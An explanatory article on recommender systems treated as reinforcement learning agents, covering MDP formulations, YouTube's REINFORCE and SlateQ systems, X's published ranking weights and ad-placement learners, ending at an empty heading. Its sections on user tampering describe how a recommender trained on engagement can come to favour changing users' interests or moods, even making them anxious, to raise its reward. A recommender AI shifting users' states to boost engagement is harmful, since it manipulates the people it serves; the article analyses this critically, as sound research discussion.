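# Recommender systems as reinforcement learning agents, and their effects on users

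## What does it mean to treat a feed as an agent and its user as the environment?

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that selects and orders the items a user sees. Recommenders choose the clips in a short-video app, the posts in a social feed, the stories on a news site's front page and the suggestions under a product in an online shop. These services hold far more items than anyone could look through, so the recommender largely determines which ones each user sees.

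Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial to make a series of decisions. The program is called the agent, and whatever it acts on is the environment. After each action, the environment returns a new situation and a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent's choices to make the total reward as large as possible. When this method is applied to a feed, the recommender is the agent and the user is the environment. *PrefRec* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2022) assigns the roles this way for short-video apps. Several of its authors worked at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company.

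### One turn of the loop

A user opens a video app that already has a record of which videos it showed her over the past weeks, how long she watched each one, and which ones she liked. The recommender uses this record to score every candidate video, then shows her one, say about baking bread. She watches three minutes of it and taps the like button. The app logs both responses, and a formula that the company's engineers wrote turns them into a reward. If the formula grants one point per minute watched and two per like, the reward is five points. The app then adds the video and her responses to the record, which the recommender uses to choose the next video.

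Clicks, likes, comments, watch time and return visits are together called engagement. Clicks and watch time are convenient rewards because they arrive immediately and can be tied to a particular item. Return visits are harder to use because, as Xue and colleagues point out, nobody can tell which recommendation caused a user to open the app more often.

The record changes after every video, but the rule for choosing videos usually changes more slowly, when engineers retrain it on the logged responses of many users.

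### The parts of the model

The standard formal model of this loop is a Markov decision process (MDP), which describes repeated choice in five parts. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses it as the general form of the recommendation task. The table shows what each part corresponds to in a video feed, and adds the policy, which the system learns in training.

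| Symbol | Name | In a video feed |
|---|---|---|
| S | States | Possible descriptions of the user: age, recent videos, how often she likes what she watches |
| A | Actions | The videos available to show next |
| P(s, a, s′) | Transition probabilities | The chance that a user in state s is in state s′ after video a |
| R(s, a) | Reward | The points earned by showing video a to a user in state s |
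| γ | Discount factor | A number from 0 to 1 that sets how much a future point counts against a present one |
| π | Policy | The rule that picks a video, given the user's state |

Production systems follow the same scheme at a larger scale. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2019) describes a YouTube recommender in which the actions are millions of videos and the user's state is a list of numbers that a neural network updates at each step.

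A good policy is one with a high expected *discounted return*, the sum

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the video on the screen now, r₁ the reward for the one after it, and so on. When γ is 0, only the first term survives, and the recommender is myopic: it goes for the largest immediate response and nothing else. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, gives a sense of the scale at the other end. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives 15 steps from now still counts as 0.86. Murphy also offers a second reading of the number, as an assumption that the interaction has a probability of 1 − γ of ending at each step. On that reading 0.99 suits a user who will watch about a hundred more videos.

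A hypothetical example shows how γ can change which video a recommender chooses. Suppose a user would watch video X for 6 minutes and it would not change her interests, so she would watch every later video for 5 minutes. She would watch video Y for only 4 minutes, but it would spark an interest that led her to watch every later video for 6. Each minute earns one point, and the session has no fixed end. With γ at 0, the recommender compares only 6 with 4 and shows X. With γ at 0.9, the discounted weights of all the later videos add up to 9, so X is worth 6 + 9 × 5 = 51 and Y is worth 4 + 9 × 6 = 58, and the recommender shows Y. It prefers Y whenever γ is above 2/3.

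### Predictors, bandits and full reinforcement learning

People often use "the algorithm" for designs that differ in this respect. The simplest is a predictor, which uses descriptions of a user and an item to estimate the chance that the user will click on the item or how many minutes they will watch it. The site then shows the item with the highest score. Training compares the predictor's estimates with what users did in the past. In the invented example, a perfect predictor of watch time would estimate 6 minutes for X and 4 for Y, so the site would show X.

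A *contextual bandit* also aims for the immediate response, but it learns from its own trials. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) describes one built for the front page of Yahoo. In each trial, the algorithm takes in the features of the current visitor and the available articles, picks an article, and receives a payoff of 1 for a click or 0 for none. It then revises its estimates. It learns nothing about the articles it did not show, so an article that by chance got few clicks from its first readers could disappear for good, even if it would have done well later. The algorithm therefore has to explore, by showing some articles that look second-best to find out more about them. Li and colleagues did this by adding a bonus to each article's estimated click rate, which was larger when there was less data. Tested on a log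 of more than 33 million events from real visitors, the method got 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit that ignored the features of users and articles.

In a bandit problem, as Murphy defines it, the situation at the next step does not depend on what the agent did at this one. That assumption is reasonable when the next visitor is a different person, but less so when the same person comes back for another video forty seconds later. A bandit with perfect estimates would show X, as the predictor would, whatever happens to the user afterwards.

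Full reinforcement learning accounts for how actions affect later states. It uses transition probabilities, or learns their effect from experience, so it can prefer Y. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Search, Recommendation, and Online Advertising*, Zhao, Xia and colleagues (2018) also distinguish MDPs from bandits by their state transitions, which bandits lack. In the MDP designs they survey, the state represents the user's preferences, and the transitions capture how those preferences change over time.

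The difference between a predictor and a reinforcement learner is in what the algorithm takes into account, which doesn't tell us how it affects the user. What people read may change them as much when a predictor chooses their news as when a reinforcement learner does, even though the predictor's calculations don't account for that change.

### From prediction to decision

The case for moving from the first design to the last is more than twenty years old. *An MDP-Based Recommender System* (Shani, Brafman and Heckerman, 2002) argued that recommendation should be treated as a sequence of decisions rather than as a prediction problem. In its example, an electronics shop can suggest a video camera, with a 0.5 chance of success, or a video recorder, with a 0.6 chance. A system that only predicts purchases would suggest the recorder. But people who buy cameras come back for accessories, so suggesting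 the camera may earn more in the end. A games console is less likely to sell than either, but it may earn more than both because its owner will buy cartridges later.

Shani, Heckerman and Brafman applied the idea to Mitos, an Israeli online bookstore. The state was the customer's last few purchases, typically three. The action was a book to recommend, and the reward was the shop's profit. They also needed transition probabilities, the chances that a customer in a given state would buy each book next. No shop would accept a system that began by recommending books at random, so they estimated these probabilities from ordinary sales. They then raised the probability for a book that the system recommends and lowered it for the others.

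The 2002 paper tested only the predictive half of the system. The full system would have looked worse than a plain predictor on old sales records, because it recommends a book for its expected value to the shop even when another book is more likely to sell. A longer paper with the same title, by Shani, Heckerman and Brafman (2005), reported a test with customers. The shop split its customers at random between the MDP and the predictor, and average profit per user session was 28% higher in the MDP group. But when the researchers reshuffled the sessions at random, 8% of the reshufflings produced a gap at least as large, so the evidence is weaker than the 28% figure suggests. They also tested policies on simulated customers whose behaviour came from the learned model itself. The best policy earned 118.5 shekels in discounted profit, against 117.0 for recommending the most likely purchase and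 116.1 for maximising immediate expected profit. Looking ahead therefore raised profit by 1 or 2% with simulated customers and perhaps 28% with real ones. Either chance inflated the live result or the simulated customers were too simple, and the experiment cannot settle which.

The 2005 paper notes that the system passes over books that a customer would buy anyway and favours those whose chance of sale rises when it recommends them. Its calculations therefore include its own influence on the customer, which matters more for later work than the profit figures.

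Recent papers still use this formulation. *RecoMind* (2025), a framework for large feeds and streaming platforms, defines the same five parts and aims at engagement over a whole session. *Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets* (2026) also starts from a discounted MDP.

### Same clicks, different people

The bookstore's model represents a customer as up to three book titles. This is convenient, but it strains the Markov assumption that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and the action. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, treats this as a requirement that the state contain everything from the past that affects the future. A chess position comes close to meeting that requirement, but neither three book titles nor a year of clicks does.

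Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, illustrate the point with two students, Alice and Bob, who have just joined a media platform. The platform recommends the same three articles on student politics to both, and both click on all three. Alice is interested in politics, but Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. If the recommender then has to predict whether each student will read an article on federal politics, it must make the same prediction for both because their records are identical, even though Alice is more likely to read it.

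A platform with more data might tell them apart, for instance by logging that Bob lingered on the photographs. Kasirzadeh and Evans hold that no practical redesign of the state would easily close the gap. This seems right, because we can always imagine another pair with the same fuller record but different reasons. We can't tell from a thought experiment how often such pairs occur or how much confusing them hurts the recommender's performance.

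This situation is usually called *partial observability*. A partially observable MDP distinguishes the true state, here everything about the user that determines what she does next, from what the agent observes. An ideal agent would assign a probability to each possible true state (70% Alice's kind of reader, 30% Bob's) and update the probabilities after each click. Murphy calls the exact computation "wildly intractable". Working systems instead use a window of recent history or a learned summary, and Shani and colleagues described their own three-book state as such an approximation.

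Kasirzadeh and Evans represent the hidden part of the user as a separate variable, θ, and draw two arrows. One runs from θ to the next recorded state, because interests affect clicks. The other runs from the recommendation to the next value of θ, because what a user reads may change their interests. They leave open how strong this second effect is and what form it takes.

### The user's place in the model

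By Sutton and Barto's convention in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily is part of its environment, even if the agent knows a good deal about it. A recommender can influence a user but cannot set her state at will, so she is part of the environment, as is the reward formula. Researchers usually model feeds this way, with a single agent, but Zhao and colleagues describe research on web search that treats the user and the search engine as two players in a cooperative game.

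It has a consequence that is easiest to read off the equation that an optimal policy satisfies:

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s, a, s′) V(s′) ]

Here V(s) is the best expected return from a user in state s, and the sum runs over the states s′ that she might be in next. Any change in her that the state captures, such as a new hobby, passing boredom or a shift in her politics, appears as a move from s to s′. The equation values this move only through V(s′), which is a forecast of engagement if the reward measures engagement. In the invented example, video Y won because it led to a state worth 6 minutes a video. The result would have been the same if Y had led to a state of equal value by making her anxious about her neighbours instead of curious about bread.

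A change in the hidden variable θ works in a similar way, except that the recommender has no record of it. The later clicks it causes still count towards the return, so training can favour recommendations that produce the change even though nothing in the system represents it. Whether such changes increase the return depends on how people respond and on how much weight γ gives to later rewards.

The mathematics of MDPs doesn't require any of this. The reward can depend on the next state, s′, as well as on s and a, and Murphy sometimes writes it that way, as do Sutton and Barto. An engineer could therefore penalise some changes in the user and credit others. But somebody would have to decide which changes are bad and find a way to detect them in the record, which isn't necessary when the reward is based on clicks and minutes.

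## Do real platforms use reinforcement learning to choose what people see?

Some do, but the documented systems mostly look ahead by minutes or hours, and many don't look ahead at all. Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) note in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, a paper from the Russian internet company VK, that recommenders typically train on immediate feedback such as clicks. A common design predicts several responses to each item, multiplies each prediction by a weight that engineers have chosen, and adds the results. Outsiders can inspect this design most closely in the For You feed on X, formerly Twitter.

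### A weighted sum of predicted responses

When a user opens the For You feed, X's software gathers a few thousand candidate posts, some from accounts she follows and some from strangers. A neural network called Phoenix estimates how likely she is to like each post, reply to it, copy its link, mute its author and so on. Each post then gets a score:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Here p₁ is the predicted probability of the first response and w₁ is its weight.

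Twitter first published this formula in 2023. No major platform had done so before, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* In that version, a predicted reply counted 13.5, a retweet 1 and a like 0.5. In the next big release, in September 2025, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) found 30 weights, all set to zero because X kept the working values elsewhere (*A Code-Level Audit of X*). X released a rewritten version in January 2026 and added the working weights on 13 August, as Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian trade press article. X has since changed some of them. The December values below come from Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an AI-assisted reading of an early December release.

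| Predicted response | August 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Follow the author | 4 | 4 |
| Send the post in a direct message | 5 | 5 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 20 |
| Block the author | −31.2 | −31.2 |
| Tap "not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 | −234 |

The penalty for "not interested" grew by 29% over these months, but the weight on likes grew by 42%. As a result, "not interested" counts 79 times as much as a like, down from 86 times in August.

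X's weights multiply the chance that this viewer will respond in a certain way, and the number of people who have already done so doesn't enter the formula. X's developers added a comment to the code to explain this after some readers in August divided the size of the report weight, 234, by the like weight, 0.5, and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are also much less likely than likes. Antipov puts their average probability at less than a thousandth of a like's. If a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.005% chance of reporting it, the chance of a like adds 0.025 to the score and the chance of a report subtracts about 0.012.

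The formula can still rank a widely liked post below a less popular one. In August, it multiplied the predicted chance of a like by 0.5, of a reply by 5 and of a "not interested" response by −43, then added the results. A post with chances of 10%, 1% and 0.1% would have scored 0.05 + 0.05 − 0.043, or about 0.06. A post with chances of 20%, 0.2% and 0.3% would have scored 0.10 + 0.01 − 0.13, or about −0.02.

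Because the formula only adds, a high chance of one response can make up for a low chance of another. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, argue that this helps posts that link to low-credibility sources, because those posts get more of their engagement from retweets and less from replies. They rebuilt the 2023 ranking code and ran it on simulated users, with posts from the 2024 US election. Of the 2,083 sets of weights they tried, 74% widened the gap in exposure in favour of low-credibility posts. A different rule, which scaled down the score of any post with few predicted replies and quotes, narrowed the gap. No real reader saw either version of the feed, so these results are evidence only about the formula.

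Every term in the sum concerns the viewer's response to one post, so in MDP terms the discount factor is 0. The other rules in the code don't change that. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the August release, describes adjustments made after the sum. An author's second post in a feed keeps 62.5% of its score and the third keeps 43.75%, while posts from strangers keep 75%. The code also includes a bandit for trying out posts by little-known authors, but X ships it switched off.

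The weights could still take the long term into account. Following an author has lasting effects, and engineers may choose the weights after watching how test groups behave over several weeks. In that case the engineers are looking ahead, and the program applies their weights to one post at a time.

### How YouTube's REINFORCE recommender learns

The YouTube recommender that Chen and colleagues described is trained by crediting each video with a discounted sum of the rewards that follow it, over a horizon of 4 to 10 hours. A recommended video that the user doesn't click gets no immediate reward.

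The policy gives each of the millions of videos a probability, which is higher the better the video's list of numbers matches the user's. Training uses an algorithm called REINFORCE. For each record of a video a that a user saw in state s, it changes the policy's parameters in proportion to

R · ∇ log π(a | s)

where R is the discounted sum of rewards from that point on. The second factor is the direction of change that makes video a more likely in state s. A video that preceded hours of watching gets a large push, and one that preceded nothing gets none.

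The mathematics assumes that the policy being trained also chose the videos in the records. A chess program can meet this condition by playing itself millions of times, but YouTube needs a real viewer for every trial, so Chen and colleagues used logs from older versions of the policy and from other recommenders on the site. Learning from such logs is called off-policy learning.

They used a simulation to show what can go wrong. It has ten items, where item 1 earns a reward of 1, item 2 earns 2, and so on. The old policy favours the bad items and shows item 1 ten times as often as item 10. Without a correction, the new policy ends up showing each item in proportion to its reward times its old probability. That product is the same for item 10 (10 × 1) as for item 1 (1 × 10), so the best and worst items each appear 4.5% of the time, and the mediocre items 5 and 6 appear most often. With the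 correction, the new policy learns to show item 10 every time.

The correction multiplies each record by an *importance weight*:

π(a | s) / β(a | s)

This is the new policy's probability of choosing the video divided by the probability under the old policies, β. If the new policy would show a video 6% of the time and the old ones showed it 2% of the time, its record counts three times. If the old policies were more likely than the new one to show a video, its record counts less than once.

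YouTube's recommenders had not logged their probabilities, so Chen and colleagues trained a second output of the network to estimate β from the choices in the log. They also capped the weight at about 20, because a rarely shown video that happened to do well could otherwise dominate the training. When they raised the cap to about 148 in a live test, watch time fell by 0.52%.

The method described so far learns to pick a single video, but YouTube shows a page of them. For a page of K videos, the *top-K correction* multiplies each record by a further factor, K(1 − π(a | s))^(K−1). With K at 16, this factor is nearly 16 for a video that the policy almost never picks, 3.3 for one that it picks 10% of the time, and 0.08 at 30%. Training therefore raises a good video's probability quickly until the video is likely to make the page, then nearly stops, which leaves some probability for other videos.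 In a second simulation, one item was worth 10, another 9 and the remaining eight 1 each. The standard correction put almost all the probability on the first item, while the top-K version kept a good share for the second. Chen and colleagues derived the factor by assuming that a user interacts with at most one video on the page and that a video's expected return doesn't depend on the videos shown with it.

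They then tested the parts one after another on YouTube's users:

- Sampling some videos at random from the policy's better candidates, and training on the results, raised watch time by 0.07%.
- The importance weight made no significant difference to watch time, but people viewed 0.53% more videos. The share of the model's suggestions from outside the most-suggested videos nearly tripled.
- The top-K correction raised watch time by 0.85%, while the number of videos viewed fell by 0.16%.

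These results come from real users, and 0.85% is a lot of viewing on a site of YouTube's size. But each test compared the system with its own previous version, using the same reward. None of them measures how much a recommender that only predicts the next response would gain from looking ahead.

The REINFORCE model also had limited control over which videos appeared on the page. It was one of many *candidate generators*, programs that each select some videos, and a separate ranking model scored those videos before users saw any of them.

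### What the importance weight leaves out

The weight that Chen and colleagues used is a shortened one. The exact weight is a product of three parts:

[ d_π(s) / d_β(s) ] × [ π(a | s) / β(a | s) ] × [ the same ratio of π to β for every later recommendation ]

In the first part, d(s) is how often users are in state s under a given policy. The full product can vary from tiny to huge, which makes training unstable, so Chen and colleagues kept only the middle part.

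Suppose that one YouTube user in a hundred is a chess enthusiast, and that a new policy would raise this to ten in a hundred by showing beginners' lessons. With the exact weight, the enthusiasts' records would count ten times, because the new policy would create ten times as many enthusiasts. With the shortened weight, they remain one in a hundred. The third part affects how the lessons are valued. If the old recommenders followed each lesson with cooking videos, which the new chess fans ignored, the lesson looks like a poor choice in the log, even though the new policy might have followed it with more chess and kept them watching.

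The system can therefore learn that certain videos lead to more viewing later in the day. But it can't calculate from the log what state users would be in after the new policy had run for a long time. The resulting error is small when the new policy resembles the old ones. The model also trained continuously on new events, with a lag of less than a day, so any changes it caused in users would show up in its later data.

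### SlateQ and the choice of a whole page

The top-K method fills a page by treating its videos separately. Other Google researchers studied how to choose a whole page, or slate, in *SlateQ* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019). If each slate counts as one action, a site that picks 10 videos out of 1,000 has about 2.6 × 10²³ possible actions, even ignoring order. No log could cover more than a tiny fraction of them.

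Ie and colleagues made the problem manageable with two assumptions about users. A user picks one item from the slate or none, and what happens next, both the reward and the user's new state, depends only on what she picked. The videos she passed over leave no trace. The value of a slate A is then an average of the values of its items:

Q(s, A) = Σ P(i | s, A) · Q̄(s, i)

P(i | s, A) is the chance that the user picks item i from this slate, and Q̄(s, i) is the long-term return if she does. The system only has to learn a long-term value for each item, not for each slate.

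In an invented example of the formula, a site has room for two of three videos. A comedy clip has an appeal of 3 and leads to 4 minutes of viewing in the long run. A news clip has an appeal of 2 and leads to 5 minutes, and a lecture has an appeal of 1 and leads to 12. Picking nothing has an appeal of 1 and leads to 0 minutes. The chance that a user makes a given choice is its appeal divided by the total appeal of the two videos shown and picking nothing.

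| Slate | Chance that she picks a video | Expected minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Comedy and news | 5/6 | (3 × 4 + 2 × 5) / 6 = 3.7 |
| Comedy and lecture | 4/5 | (3 × 4 + 1 × 12) / 5 = 4.8 |
| News and lecture | 3/4 | (2 × 5 + 1 × 12) / 4 = 5.5 |

A slate chosen to maximize clicks would show comedy and news. The slate with the highest long-term value leaves out the comedy clip, the most appealing of the three, because it would draw the user away from the lecture.

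The second assumption is doubtful for some feeds. Someone who scrolls past ten alarming headlines without opening any may still end up in a different mood, and SlateQ cannot represent that change.

For the live test on YouTube, Ie and colleagues learned the item values with SARSA, a method named after the data it uses (state, action, reward, next state, next action). Since the next action comes from the existing recommender's log, each value describes what a video leads to if that recommender makes all later choices. The new system then picked the slates with the highest values. This is a *one-step policy improvement*, which improves each choice on the assumption that later choices are made as before. Full reinforcement learning would learn new values for the improved policy, improve it again, and repeat until the policy stopped changing.

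Even this single step produced significantly more engagement than YouTube's existing myopic system. This is more direct evidence that looking ahead increases engagement than the REINFORCE tests provided, because here the control group's recommender didn't look ahead.

### Systems from 2025 and 2026

The newer designs differ mainly in where the reward comes from. RecoMind trains its policy on simulated users, whose responses come from the platform's existing predictive models. Chen and colleagues had considered realistic simulation unworkable in 2019. In a live test on a video streaming platform, RecoMind increased the number of videos that people watched for more than ten seconds by 15.8% and made sessions of at least ten interactions 4.7% longer. The policy is trained to maximize reward only within a session. Because the simulated users respond as the existing models predict, the policy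 can exploit later effects of its recommendations only if those models already capture them.

Kuaishou's OneRec (2025) replaces the usual chain of candidate generators and rankers with one generative model, which produces recommendations as strings of codes, much as a language model produces text. In the reinforcement learning stage, the model generates video recommendations, a reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

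Matveev and colleagues object that such training only aligns the generator with the reward model, which is itself a ranking model, and doesn't optimise long-term reward. They say the same of another system, OxygenREC. The objection seems right wherever the ranker predicts immediate responses. The generator then learns to propose what the ranker would have put first, so it takes no more account of long-term effects than X's weighted sum does, even though it is trained by reinforcement learning. If a company trained its ranker to predict how much people would watch over the following week, the training would optimise the generator for predicted viewing over that week.

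The VK researchers' own design learns from logs, as YouTube's did. It recommends music, with a reward of 1 for a like plus up to 0.1 depending on how much of the track the listener heard. The discount factor is 0.9, so a like ten tracks from now counts for 0.35. The researchers restore some of what Chen and colleagues left out by including the ratios for several later recommendations in the importance weight. They still drop the ratios for earlier recommendations, which would correct for how often the new policy brings listeners to a given state, so the chess problem partly remains.

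Their evidence is offline, so no listeners heard the system's recommendations. They trained on Yambda-5B, a public dataset of music listening, and estimated how much reward the new policy would have earned in each session. The estimate combines reweighted real rewards from the log with a model's predictions of listener feedback. In theory it is accurate if either the weights or the feedback model is accurate. By this estimate, the policy beat two other versions, one trained only to predict the next track and the other only to predict the next track the listener would enjoy. In another experiment, the system simulated a listener's future responses before each choice, and more simulation led to higher predicted long-term returns.

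### The "long-term addiction machine"

In a 2019 New York Times article, Kevin Roose described YouTube's REINFORCE system as a long-term addiction machine. "Long-term" is hard to reconcile with a horizon of 4 to 10 hours, which covers an evening's viewing. The researchers, Chen and colleagues, also used the term loosely when they wrote that they were maximising users' long-term satisfaction.

They discussed only watch time and the number of videos viewed, and measured neither satisfaction nor addiction. They took the 0.53% rise in videos viewed as a sign that people were enjoying themselves more, but the number could also have risen because people kept clicking when nothing held their interest. Testing for addiction would require following people for weeks and finding out whether they watched more than they wanted to.

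Roose's phrase does capture the incentive. Training credits a video with the viewing that follows it, and an evening someone regrets counts as much as one she enjoyed. A system with a short horizon can still have lasting effects, because a habit can form over many evenings even if the system treats each one separately. Research on return visits and notifications does use horizons of days, because it measures whether people open an app at all.

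### Do public datasets contain long-term effects?

Researchers outside the companies rarely have access to a live feed, so they often test their methods on public datasets of ratings and reviews. In *Towards Validating Long-Term User Feedbacks in Interactive Recommendation Systems*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2023) asked whether such data can show a benefit from planning ahead. They compared reinforcement learning recommenders with a greedy model that always picks the item with the highest predicted immediate reward.

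The greedy model collected more total reward than the reinforcement learners, which were designed to maximise it. Giving future rewards more weight made the recommendations worse. Lee and colleagues concluded that, in these datasets, what users were shown at one step had hardly any long-term effect on their later feedback.

Recommendations could still have lasting effects on people that this finding doesn't capture. Ratings datasets record immediate reactions to each item, but not how long people stayed or whether they came back, so effects on either would not appear in the data. The finding does cast doubt on many published comparisons, because if a reinforcement learner beats a weak baseline on ratings data, its advantage probably doesn't come from planning ahead.

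Yambda-5B is richer because it separates tracks a system recommended from those listeners looked up themselves. But VK's feedback model can learn a lasting effect only if the effect appears in those listening histories.

### What the platforms have not published

Outsiders now have X's model weights but can't verify that X runs the public code. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where the 2025 release depended on models, lists or settings that it didn't contain. The 2026 releases filled some of these gaps and left others. For instance, X now labels posts that fish for replies, and says in its description of the label that predicted replies won't count towards those posts' scores. Mick could not confirm that this is in force, because the last switch is missing from the public code.

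The weights also show only how much X values a response, not why the model predicts it. This was already a concern in 2026, before X released the weights. In the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, Gregor Wiedemann called the new code less transparent than it first appears. Older versions contained explicit preferences, such as one for Elon Musk's posts, but a neural network now selects the posts.

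Less is public about YouTube. Chen and colleagues didn't report the reward formula, the discount factor, or how many of the videos people saw came from the REINFORCE model. Their paper describes the system as it was in 2018, so we can't tell from it what YouTube runs today.

The largest gap in what outsiders know is how X's engineers choose the weights. If they choose them for their effect on how often users return, the feed is tuned for a long-term goal that isn't in the formula. Even an outsider who had every weight would need to see the company's internal experiments to know whether this happens.

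## How does advertising revenue enter the reward?

X ranks posts by adding up responses, none of which is a payment, and Chen and colleagues tested their YouTube recommender on watch time and videos viewed. X and YouTube both sell advertising, so money must influence their feeds in some other way. Engineers can use engagement as a proxy for revenue or add revenue to the reward, or managers can use revenue to decide which version of a recommender to keep.

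### Three routes from advertising to the feed

Engagement can stand in for ad revenue because people who watch more see more ads. *DEAR* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2019), a paper on ad placement, used a million sessions from Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok. The app delivered videos in short lists, and 55% of the lists contained an ad, so users saw about half an ad on average for each additional list they watched. A recommender trained on watch time would therefore raise ad revenue even with no information about ads.

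Advertising revenue is not proportional to engagement. At Pandora, an American internet radio service, advertisers limit how often a person hears the same ad in a day. Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* that people who listen for many hours often use up the ads available to them. Their later hours then contain fewer ads, so an extra hour from such a listener counts in full as engagement but earns little. The two goals can also conflict, since every ad takes a place that a more engaging item could have had. Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, call engagement and revenue "often conflicting objectives".

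Engineers can deal with the conflict by including revenue in the reward. The Israeli bookstore's recommender, an early example, used profit as its reward. A feed that carries ads usually needs a reward that includes both engagement and revenue.

Revenue can also shape a recommender without being part of its reward. Suppose a company trains two recommenders on watch time alone, gives each to a million users, and keeps the one that earns more from ads. After many such tests, the company will have a recommender that earns well, but someone who read its reward formula would not learn this. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes a criterion that Google developed for judging experiments on its search ads. The criterion includes a prediction of how users will respond to ads months later.

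### The joint reward and the price of one more ad

The simplest reward that includes both goals is

r = e + λm

where e is engagement, m is ad revenue, and the weight λ sets how much engagement a unit of money is worth.

An invented example shows how λ affects the number of ads. A user watches a video feed one screen at a time. She spends 2 minutes on each screen, and its usual ads earn 1 cent. If a minute counts as one point and a cent as λ points, each screen is worth 2 + λ points. After each screen, she stays for another with probability 0.9, so she watches an average of 10 screens, counting the one she is on. Without further discounting, those 10 screens are worth 20 + 10λ points.

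The recommender can add one more ad to the current screen, which would earn 1 cent but lower the chance that the user stays for the next screen from 0.90 to 0.85.

gain = λ × 1

expected loss = 0.05 × (20 + 10λ) = 1 + 0.5λ

The reward is the same with or without the ad when λ is 2, meaning that a cent of revenue counts for as much as two minutes of viewing. The recommender adds the ad only if λ is higher than that.

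The weight λ appears in both the gain and the loss because a user who leaves won't see later ads. Even a recommender rewarded only for revenue would compare the 1 cent it gains from the ad with an expected loss of 0.5 cents, and it would reject an ad that earned less than 0.5 cents. A myopic recommender counts no loss, so it adds the ad at any positive λ. A long enough horizon can therefore restrain advertising even if the reward doesn't include the user's enjoyment.

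### Systems that learn where to place ads

Researchers at Michigan State University and ByteDance, the owner of Douyin and TikTok, built two systems of this kind, DEAR and RAM. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2020) describe RAM in *Jointly Learning to Recommend and Advertise*. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2021) developed a third system, *Cross DQN*, at Meituan, a Chinese delivery and local services company. All three use deep Q-networks, neural networks that estimate the long-term return of each possible action in the current state.

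| | DEAR | RAM | Cross DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Videos and ads the user has seen, the list about to appear, device and app version | The same, except that the system also chooses the list | Candidate ads and ordinary items, the user's age, gender and history, the time of the order |
| Action | Add one ad or none, and choose which ad and where | Choose six videos, then add one ad or none | For each slot on the screen, ad or ordinary item |
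| Reward | Ad income, plus a weight times whether the user continues | Watch time for the video chooser, continuing for the ad chooser | Ad income and fees, plus a weight times a score for clicks and orders |
| Data | 1 million sessions, March 2019 | 1 million sessions, March 2019 | 12.7 million requests, March 2021 |
| Tested on | Simulated users | Simulated users | Simulated and real users |

DEAR receives a list of six videos from a separate recommender. For each candidate ad, its network outputs eight values, one for each of the seven possible positions and one for leaving the ad out. Its reward puts the weight on the user's continuing instead of on money:

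r = ad income + α × (1 if the user continues, 0 if she leaves)

Dividing this by α gives the joint reward with λ = 1/α, and the best policy stays the same because every reward is divided by the same number. Over a simulated session, DEAR collected a total reward of 10.96, against 9.12 for the platform's existing method. The same network with ordinary supervised training reached 9.94, which suggests that more than half of the gain came from looking ahead. The total combines ad revenue and whether users continue, so we can't tell from it how much of the gain came from each.

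In simulated sessions, RAM produced 19.6 minutes of viewing and ad revenue of 1.49 in the platform's units, compared with 17.6 minutes and 1.07 for the weakest comparison method. The strongest comparison method, which used separate reinforcement learners for videos and ads, reached 19.0 minutes and 1.34. A variant of RAM first shortlists the ad placements that best keep users watching, then chooses the one that brings in the most ad revenue. It reached 19.5 minutes and 1.56.

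In RAM, revenue is missing from the reward that trains the ad chooser. The network learns only how each placement affects whether the user continues, and the system adds weighted revenue when it picks an ad:

score = long-term value of continuing + λ × revenue from this ad

Zhao and colleagues designed it this way because an auction among advertisers determines which ad wins and what its advertiser pays. RAM therefore omits one part of the loss in the invented example, the 0.5λ of later ad income that disappears if the user leaves. It would run the same risk of losing a user whether that user's next ten screens would earn a lot or almost nothing.

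Both papers report the same numbers of sessions, users and videos, so they probably share a dataset and shouldn't count as two independent successes. Both results also depend on how well the simulated users imitate people's reactions to ads.

Cross DQN has the strongest evidence because Meituan tested it on real users. Liao and colleagues compared it with ads in fixed positions. Ad revenue rose 12.9%, the fees merchants pay on orders rose 10.2%, and a user experience score rose 9.1%. The overall share of ads was the same in both cases, so the gains came from where the ads went and who saw them.

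The system controls the share of ads by penalising any difference between a target and the average share over thousands of requests. It can therefore show many ads to one person and few to another. If half of users saw 40% ads and the other half saw none, the average would be 20%, the same as if everyone saw 20%.

Two details weaken the result as a case for reinforcement learning. First, the experience score is 2 for an order, 1 for a click without an order, and 0 otherwise, so it measures shopping more than enjoyment, and Meituan earns a fee on the orders. Second, a simpler ranking formula without reinforcement learning can also move ads around. Compared with fixed positions, it achieved about 63% of Cross DQN's gain in ad revenue and about 76% of its gain in experience in the offline tests, though only a third of its gain in fees. The live test didn't include that formula.

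People at Meituan set the target for the share of ads, so they have to judge how many ads users will tolerate over months. None of the three systems could estimate this from its own reward, because its calculations stop when the user leaves.

### Training a model to write the ads

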